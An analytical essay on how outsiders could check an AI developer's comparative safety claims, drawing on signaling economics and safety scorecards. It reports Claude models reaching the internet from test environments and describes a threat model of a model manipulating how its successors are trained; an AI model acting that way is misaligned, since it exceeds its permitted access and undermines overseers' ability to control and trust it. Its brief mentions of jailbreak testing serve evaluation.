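# How outsiders could verify an AI developer's claim to handle dangerous capabilities more safely than its rivals

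## What the claim says and who has to be convinced

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Some of these models have dangerous capabilities, meaning they can do things that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or acting against their developer's intentions. Developers' safeguards include training models to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and restricting access. Some developers also claim to handle dangerous capabilities more safely than other developers do. Outsiders have trouble checking this comparative safety claim because much of the evidence is confidential and a comparison needs evidence from at least two competing companies.

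Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made such a claim on June 12, 2026, three days after releasing a model named Fable 5. In the weeks before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says these tests showed that the safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". Earlier on June 12, the US government had issued an export-control order against the model, which the Trump administration blamed on the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

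Anthropic named no rival model and gave no measure of effectiveness. A reader cannot tell whether the same testers spent as many hours on models from OpenAI or Google. "More effective" could mean that attackers needed longer to find a jailbreak, which is a way around the safeguards, or that each jailbreak unlocked less. Anthropic did report that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a single method that opens up a wide range of forbidden capabilities. Readers would need the same information about other companies' models to make a comparison.

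In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that its approach made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market. So it claimed better safeguards but comparable risk. These claims are consistent if Fable 5 is more capable than the other models, because a more capable model needs stronger safeguards to keep risk at the same level.

Anthropic words the claim differently elsewhere, and the wording affects what evidence could count against it. Its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, states an aim to "constantly set the industry bar for AI safety and security", which no test result can refute because it is an aim. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a forecast instead. When discussing AI that can automate research, the company says it expects to "lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI", and immediately adds that it cannot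 guarantee how safe such AI will be.

The broadest version of the claim is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave that position to developers who focus less on safety. The company's reason for building the technology at all depends on this comparison, and would fail if Anthropic were no safer than those developers. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, seems to accept that the burden of proof lies with Anthropic. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), she wrote of the company's progress towards its charter that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

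### The documents and the organisations

Outsiders learn much of what they know about these matters from documents that developers write about themselves. One such document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which protections. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it centres on a table of capability thresholds. For example, if a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain filters, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and certain security measures. The framework is voluntary and changes often. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, was the fifth that year.

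A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risks from all of a developer's models together, often with a private version and a redacted public one. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months that covers its released models and some it uses only internally, and includes an argument about whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than sixty pages on the danger that the models themselves might act harmfully.

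Even so, a risk report mostly describes one company. The framework requires Anthropic to compare itself with competitors only if the company both judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and defends going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems pose the risk anyway.

The two Anthropic rivals that matter most for the comparison are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes the Gemini models.

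Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test developers' models or review their practices. METR is an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own and examines developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in testing models for deception and hidden goals. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests models from several developers, in some cases before release. Some evaluators now also work inside the companies, as embedded evaluators.

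An assessor's independence from the developer is a matter of degree. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the contracts first-hand but also stand to gain from more auditing.

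### Five parts of the claim

"Handles dangerous capabilities more safely" covers several different activities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separates some of them. He says that whether someone can misuse an AI system depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model, in his account, depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who examines one component in isolation can draw a false conclusion about the whole organisation.

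An outsider can split the claim into five parts and check each separately:

- protection of model weights
- safeguards against misuse
- conduct of models in internal use
- how the company makes release decisions
- response when something goes wrong.

**Protection of model weights.** Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Safeguards on the public product don't prevent misuse of stolen weights, because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts, Anthropic's framework recommends that all developers reach security roughly in line with SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation alone. At this threshold, it promises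 to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider set of uses.

Safeguards against misuse are the easiest part of the claim for outsiders to test, since anyone with an account can try to get round them. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 blocks responses in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that in most cases a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Outsiders need to check both how strong the filters are and where they apply. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported Anthropic's disclosure that over 11 months it ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters. Anthropic also downgraded its own verdict from February. A tester who attacked only the public product would have missed this gap in the filters' coverage.

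Part of the claim concerns how models behave when the developer uses them internally. Developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, sometimes before any customer has access. Anthropic's framework describes in detail the danger that a model with wide access inside an AI company could manipulate how the company trains its successors, or the evidence that staff use to assess their safety. To check this part of the claim, an outsider would need to know what the models did and what the company's monitoring would have caught. The August risk report includes an appendix on internal monitoring, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from October 9, 2026 on unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use. These are the company's own accounts, and most readers can't see the logs behind them.

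**Release decisions.** At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the framework, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies, urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Outsiders cannot identify a body at any of these three companies that is independent of management and routinely makes the final decision.

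The reasons for a particular decision are harder still to see. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Fortune that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it was "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". She was stating a conclusion, and outsiders judging the decision would also want to know who disagreed and what test result would have stopped the release.

Part of the claim concerns how a company responds when something goes wrong: how soon it notices a failure, whom it tells and what it changes. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems, according to the summary on its *Security* page. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the count had risen to four by September, after a scan of about 481 million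 transcripts. The incidents count against the company's control of its tests, but the search counts in favour of its response, even though a company that had never searched would have a cleaner public record.

A developer can lead on one part and trail on another. The *AI Safety Index*, which uses different categories, ranked Anthropic first in five of six domains and OpenAI first in the sixth, risk assessment. There is also no obvious way to combine the parts into an overall score, because their importance depends on the threat. Filters matter a great deal against an amateur who wants help with a pathogen, but much less against an intelligence service that would rather steal the weights.

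### Safer than rivals, or safe enough

A comparative claim says that a developer is safer than others, while an absolute claim says that its risk is below an acceptable limit, whatever anyone else does. Either claim can be true without the other.

Whether a company is safer than its rival is a separate question from whether it is safe enough. Suppose society will tolerate a one in 100,000 chance per year that a company's models contribute to a catastrophe. If Company A's chance is one in 1,000 and its rival's is one in 100, A is ten times safer than its rival, but its risk is 100 times the limit. If A's chance is instead one in a million and its rival's is one in two million, A is safe enough, but its claim to be safer than its rival is false.

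Mowshowitz (2026) drew this distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the company, writing that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

Anthropic changed its position on this in 2026. Under its earlier framework, it committed to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. In the third version, which took effect in February, it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits only to the former. Its reason is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

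This argument has some merit, but it makes the comparative claim more important. Unlike a company that holds itself to an absolute limit, a company that defends a release by pointing to the risks its rivals pose needs information about those rivals, who hold most of the evidence.

### Who would act on the claim

**Regulators** who believed the claim could inspect the careful company less often and its competitors more, or let it release models that they would hold back if they came from a competitor. But for many decisions, such as whether a model may stay on the market, regulators need to know whether the model is safe enough, and they can't learn that from a ranking of developers.

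**Rival developers** have a commercial reason to doubt the claim, since it also promotes a competitor at their expense. If they believed it, they could copy the practices, or hold back a model of their own with less fear of losing ground to a reckless competitor. Under its framework, for example, Anthropic aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. As an outsider to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic has the same trouble checking their safety as they have checking Anthropic's.

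**Customers** could move their contracts. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Dario Amodei told Fortune, describing how safety work had helped Anthropic sell to companies. Customers choose between suppliers, so they need a comparison, but they may care about only some of the five parts. A bank wants a model that does not leak its data or damage its systems. It has less reason to pay for checks on the risk of stolen weights or an engineered pathogen, because that harm would fall largely on people outside the contract. Investors and insurers, who Brundage and colleagues say also need reliable verification, would have to price some of that wider risk.

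**The public** would act mainly through politics. People who believed the claim might accept Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier and see less need for laws that slow every developer down. People who thought it false, or true but irrelevant because no developer is safe enough, might want those laws sooner. Everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe whichever company's products they use, even if they use none.

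## When a developer's claim should change a listener's mind

A developer gains if listeners believe it is careful. This incentive limits how much its claim alone should change their minds, though the claim may still be true. The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change a listener's mind. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

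### Likelihood ratios

A listener who thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless starts with odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Suppose 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones would issue a reassuring statement about safety. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, so the statement raises the listener's belief that the developer is careful from 50% to about 51%. If the developer instead does something that 40% of careful developers would do but only 10% of careless ones would, the ratio is 4, the new odds are 4 to 1, and the belief rises to 80%.

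In this example, the costly act is far better evidence than the statement because careless developers rarely do it, even though most careful developers never do it. Listeners can also learn from what a developer doesn't do.

| What the listener observes | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring statement | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
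| No statement | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Costly act | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| No costly act | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |

A developer that failed to issue the usual statement would lose much more credibility than the others gain by issuing it.

Listeners who start with different beliefs will still differ after seeing the same evidence. A rival's chief executive who gives the claim a 10% chance would raise that only to about 31% after the same costly act. A second act with the same likelihood ratio would raise it to 64%, provided the two acts are independent evidence. Ten statements from one press office are not independent, so listeners shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios together.

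To judge a developer's claim that it is safer than a rival, the listener also needs to know what the rival did. Suppose the listener starts at 50% for each of two companies and judges them separately. If Company A does the costly act and Company B, given the same opportunity, does not, the odds are 6 to 1 that A is the careful one and B the careless one, rather than the reverse. If B never had the opportunity, those odds are 4 to 1. If both do it, the listener thinks better of each but has no reason to prefer either.

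Nobody can look up these percentages. The figure for developers that care little about safety is especially hard to estimate, because the listener has to imagine why they might do the same thing.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender gives up nothing to send and the receiver cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

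Suppose a developer's safeguards deserve a score between 0 and 100, every score is equally likely, and only the developer knows the real one. Listeners want to give exactly as much trust as the safeguards deserve, while the developer always wants 10 points more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the trust given and the trust it wants. If listeners took precise scores at face value, every developer would add 10 points, so listeners would have no reason to believe them. Developers can credibly send at most two messages, "weak" for scores below 30 and "strong" for scores above 30. Listeners respond with trust of 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A developer that deserves 28 wants 38, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly sends "weak". If developers want 25 or more points of extra trust, listeners can learn nothing from any message. A company that is seeking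 customers and investors while trying to avoid strict regulation may well want that much.

A sender's claims can become more reliable when it deals with the same receiver repeatedly. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on how AI systems report their own uncertainty, reviews research in which senders become more honest to build credibility, although a sender's concern for its reputation can also harm the receiver when their interests conflict. Reputation encourages honesty most where failures show up quickly. Customers soon notice if a developer exaggerates how reliable its service is, but exaggerated claims about protection against engineered pathogens may go undetected for years.

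A costly signal can be convincing even when a claim alone is not. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. In a simple version of his model, able workers produce 2 units and less able workers produce 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Education doesn't make workers more productive, but each unit of it costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5. If employers require 1.5 units, the education raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs an able worker only 0.75, so able workers enrol. It would cost a less able worker 1.5, so less able workers don't. Employers are then right to believe that educated workers are more able.

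An expensive act should therefore change a listener's mind only if a careless developer would lose more by it than a careful one, and if the reward for winning listeners' trust is larger than the careful developer's loss but smaller than the careless one's. Giving $100 million to charity costs both the same. Letting outside inspectors read internal safety records takes some staff time from both, but the careless developer also faces the consequences of whatever the inspectors find.

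### When silence should count as bad news

A developer can hide some kinds of evidence but cannot fake them. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) traces the study of this case to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published on it in 1981. If a developer can withhold information but cannot lie, listeners should treat its silence as bad news.

Suppose four developers each hold a certified score for resistance to break-ins: 90, 70, 50 and 30. Listeners know that every developer has a score. If nobody published, listeners would assume the average of 60, so the developer with 90 publishes. The average among the other three is 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The developer with 50 then does the same, and listeners correctly infer that the last one has 30. Economists call this unravelling. The conditions for it don't hold in AI, so developers keep a great deal to themselves,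 and listeners can't treat every undisclosed result as an admission of a poor one. If the conditions did hold, regulators would hardly need to compel disclosure.

Disclosure can harm the developer that discloses. If publishing sets a developer back by the equivalent of 25 points, the developer with 90 still publishes, but the developer with 70 would end up with 45, which is worse than the average of 50 it gets by keeping quiet. A silent developer could then have anything from 30 to 70. For AI developers, the harm is partly commercial, since details of training and safeguards can help competitors, and partly a matter of security. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Describing the unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of them Anthropic published a cryptographic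 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the description. Anthropic can use the hash to prove later that it already had the description, but nobody else can judge the flaw in the meantime.

Listeners also can't check much of what developers do disclose, so these disclosures are closer to cheap talk. In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, government lawyers argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). The lawyers had an interest in saying so, but few customers have more resources than the Pentagon for checking a supplier. Some lies do come at a cost, however, a case Kartik studied. A developer that falsifies test results risks leaks from its staff and lawsuits from investors, so its published figures deserve more weight than vague claims about safety.

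Finally, listeners often don't know what evidence exists. A developer may publish nothing because it never tested its model for some danger, or because it ran the test and disliked the result. Suppose half of all developers have run a certain test, half of all models would pass it, and every developer with a pass publishes. Then a third of the silent developers have models that would pass, and developers with bad results can hide among those that never ran the test. If listeners knew that every developer had run the test, they would conclude that all the silent ones had failed. A rule requiring every developer to run the test would therefore stop developers from hiding bad results this way, even if it didn't require anyone to publish.

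### How researchers have applied these ideas to AI

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an earlier report led by Brundage, considers how developers could make claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy that other people can verify. It says that a developer earns trust by providing evidence for its claims, and it defines a trustworthy developer as one that routinely provides enough evidence. The report adds that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, which also depends heavily on whether suitable laws exist and whether anyone enforces them.

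The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, brought in costly signals with *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which includes a case study on how companies develop and release language models. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through. It describes four kinds:

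- tying hands, where the sender makes a public commitment and suffers if it breaks it
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start, for example by building test facilities
- installment costs, which it pays over time, for example through continuing verification
- reducible costs, which it pays up front but can later offset, for example by investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

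Developers use safety frameworks to try to bind their own future conduct. This works only if breaking a promise harms the developer, and a developer can avoid much of that harm by rewriting the promise first, as Anthropic did when it loosened its commitments in February 2026.

CSET's definition of a costly signal omits Spence's condition that the act must cost careless developers more than careful ones, so an act can meet the definition and still reveal little about how careful a developer is. CSET does warn that companies may assess costs differently from governments, that officials may misread a signal if they can't judge the technology, and that a sender's signals can contradict one another.

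Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the theory to countries, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that present conduct may be a poor guide to future conduct, because an aggressive state could feign restraint until it had the power it wanted. Intentions can also change when new leaders take charge or current ones change their minds.

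Both difficulties also apply to companies. A developer's restraint with a model worth a few billion dollars is weaker evidence that it would show restraint with one worth a hundred times as much. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make the feared act difficult or impossible whatever the actor later wanted. They are more hopeful when the listener is merely unsure of the actor's power and intentions, since a modest increase in confidence might then be enough.

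### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic did two things in 2026 that could count as costly signals. In February it rejected the Pentagon's terms for using its models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon), Amodei (2026) wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Anthropic would not drop its exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and he objected to the weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human.

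A signal's value depends on what the sender expects to lose by acting, and Anthropic acted after it had been threatened. According to Amodei, the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Anthropic lost its contract the next day and received the label in March. In court filings quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, finance chief Krishna Rao said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon work alone, and that the loss across the whole business could reach several billion. Rao was trying to persuade a court to lift the label, so he had reason to choose high figures.

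The refusal also brought in users. Claude overtook ChatGPT in US app downloads the day after Anthropic lost the contract, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), although the long-term effect on the business was unclear. On March 2, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year, though some of that growth may predate the dispute. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people were signing up each day by March 6. Free users probably bring in far less money than military and corporate contracts, but the gain in users makes marketing a possible motive for the refusal.

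If Anthropic refused because it cared about the harm, it should have had the exclusions before the public was paying attention, and it should keep them as losses mount and that attention fades. If it refused in order to attract users and staff, it should look for a compromise once the losses exceed the gains.

Amodei says that Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included the two uses, a claim that anyone with access to the contracts could check. A San Francisco judge struck down one of the Pentagon's designations in August, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel one by two votes to one in late September. Anthropic was still refusing at that point, though it put its lost business in the billions, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Care explains this record better than marketing does, although a company that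 has staked its reputation on a refusal also finds it hard to back down.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, so the two companies can be compared to some extent. But OpenAI chose after seeing the consequences of refusal, and the two companies' terms may have differed.

Anthropic's refusal is relevant mainly to the part of the comparative safety claim about release decisions, because the company accepted a large expected loss to keep a limit it had set itself.

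The Pentagon drew the opposite conclusion from the same act. Defense News reported that the appeals court's majority sided with the Pentagon's argument that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The employers in Spence's signaling model agree on what education signals because they all want able workers, but Anthropic's audiences disagree about what a careful developer would do.

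### Restricting the release of Mythos

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. On its face, this is a costly signal, because a careless developer would have preferred to sell the model to everyone.

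Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, saw a seven-year routine of "scare, hype, release". Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported a suspicion that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve more users. Anthropic said it restricted access purely for safety. If it was short of capacity, it gave up little by restricting access, and a careless developer might have done the same.

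Outside testing supported the claim that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Willison (2026), an independent developer, also supported restricting the model in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. However, evidence that a model is dangerous does not rule out publicity as a company's motive for restricting it.

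Anthropic's motive for limiting the release would have affected when it widened access. If the motive was safety, it would have waited until its safeguards passed a test it had set in advance. If it wanted publicity, it would have waited until attention had built up, perhaps around a financial event. If it was short of computing capacity, it would have waited until it had more.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). On June 2, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards such a release would need. Yet Anthropic later said that testers had spent the weeks before the release attacking Fable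 5's safeguards. Perhaps the company considered them unfinished on June 2 and ready a week later, but the sequence is awkward for the view that it was acting out of concern for safety.

The release itself is much weaker evidence than its timing. Marcus's routine ends in release, but Anthropic had also said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. The release was likely on both readings, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

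Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The Decoder pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT while Anthropic still limited Mythos to a small group. For more than six weeks, Anthropic held back a product while its main competitor sold a similar one. Either caution or a shortage of capacity could explain that, but a simple wish for sales could not.

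OpenAI also announced a limited preview of a specialised model for security work, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 7, 2026). Perhaps developers give up less than it appears when they restrict such models, or perhaps OpenAI is careful too. Either way, restricting a hacking model distinguishes Anthropic less now that OpenAI has done it too.

The technology newsletter Stratechery, in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified and that Anthropic believes its own reasons, but observes that the company's safety decisions also tend to be good for business. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all users' data for 30 days, which it said would help prevent jailbreaks. Stratechery expects the company to train on such data eventually because it is valuable. Anthropic also announced that it would secretly weaken the model's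 help with building other advanced language models, then backed down and agreed to tell users when the limit applied. When safety and profit favour the same act, careless developers have a reason to do it too, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 even if the developer is sincere.

The restriction created its own risk by concentrating power in a private company and giving attackers a much stronger incentive to steal the model weights, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted.

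Anthropic could help outsiders choose between these interpretations by publishing any release criteria it set in April, the safeguard test results from early June, and records of its spare computing capacity that spring. Criteria that it wrote in April and met in June would be hard to explain as marketing.

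## Scorecards of published practices and kept promises

Several organisations rate AI developers against the same criteria, so their scorecards are more useful for testing a comparative safety claim than documents that describe one company. But the raters rely mostly on what developers publish, so a high score can mean that a company behaves well, discloses a lot, or both.

### The AI Safety Index

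The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment: tests for dangerous capabilities, and testing by outsiders
- Current Harms: safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use
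- Safety Frameworks: how the company's published policy identifies and limits risks
- Existential Safety: plans, monitoring and research for controlling much more capable AI
- Governance and Accountability: legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
- Information Sharing: transparency, incident reporting and positions on regulation.

The evidence came from public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

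The table gives the overall scores with those that the institute published in July 2025 and December 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
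| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.33 |

The top three hardly changed between December and July. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C on the scorecard because its score slipped from just above 2.3 to just below it, although the grade is still given as C+ in the report's text.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell from fourth to seventh. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that in December, Meta was the only American company that had not answered the survey. In July, Meta answered and xAI did not. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, so the changes in rank may partly reflect cooperation with the institute. The reviewers also had other reasons, as Meta had published a more detailed safety framework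 and people had reportedly used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children.

OpenAI came second overall but first in Risk Assessment, where two reviewers thought its tests covered the broadest range of risks. Its lead there was small, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received a C+. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained an independent review of its tests.

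Most of Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI comes from the domains least closely tied to dangerous capabilities. In Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, the published letter grades average 2.10 for Anthropic and 1.97 for OpenAI. In the other three domains, they average 3.00 and 2.23. These averages are approximate because the letter grades are rounded. The other three domains include some relevant practices, such as protecting whistleblowers, but they also cover watermarking, user privacy and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Kulp reported that the institute itself had recruited signatories for that statement.

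The July edition added indicators for major incidents and military use. Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements", although xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence work. Anthropic still received the highest grade in Current Harms, but reviewers should apply each indicator to every company they compare.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or merely discloses little about good ones. It cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this. As a result, the Index barely covers one of the five parts of the comparative safety claim.

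Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters show how much it matters that the grades assume companies are truthful. In August, the company disclosed that it had run exchanges with contractors without these filters. The institute had stopped collecting evidence in June, so its reviewers graded Anthropic without knowing this.

The reviewers' opinions may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator rewards leaders for publicly acknowledging such risks, which is easy to do. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights, and that these companies' customers can add their own safety controls. Releasing weights could explain a low mark for protecting safeguards against retraining,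 but not Mistral's lack of a published safety framework.

### How to read a lead of 0.38

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, or about one step on the grading scale, such as from C+ to B-. The institute publishes only the average of the reviewers' grades, so readers cannot tell how closely they agreed.

Suppose four reviewers graded both companies in every domain and Anthropic's average lead was 0.38. All four might have put Anthropic ahead by 0.38, or one might have put it ahead by 1.52 while the other three saw no difference. The standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary from one panel to another, is zero in the first case and 0.38 in the second. In the second case, another panel of the same size could easily have rated the two companies equal or put OpenAI ahead.

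The grades are even harder to interpret. Two reviewers could agree on all the facts but give different grades because one cares more about outside testing and the other about bug bounties. All the reviewers also worked from the same evidence sheets, so averaging grades from more reviewers would not remove an error in those sheets.

Anthropic has come first in the last three editions, by 0.54, 0.36 and 0.38 points, so its lead is probably not a fluke of one round of grading. But the three results are not independent, because the indicators stayed largely the same and the panel barely changed between the last two editions. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain, or the number of reviewers who placed Anthropic above OpenAI, without identifying its reviewers.

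### Whether other scorecards agree

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to twelve companies, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each criterion from 0% to 100%, where 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the practice. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked it. The paper gives a reason for every score, so readers can check any they doubt.

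Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. Anthropic led on limiting risks and on governance, and OpenAI led on identifying and analysing risks. The one-point gap between their overall scores means very little, since the raters scored each criterion in steps of 10 to 25 points and say that reasonable people could disagree about how to score a passage. They also scored Anthropic's framework before its February 2026 rewrite.

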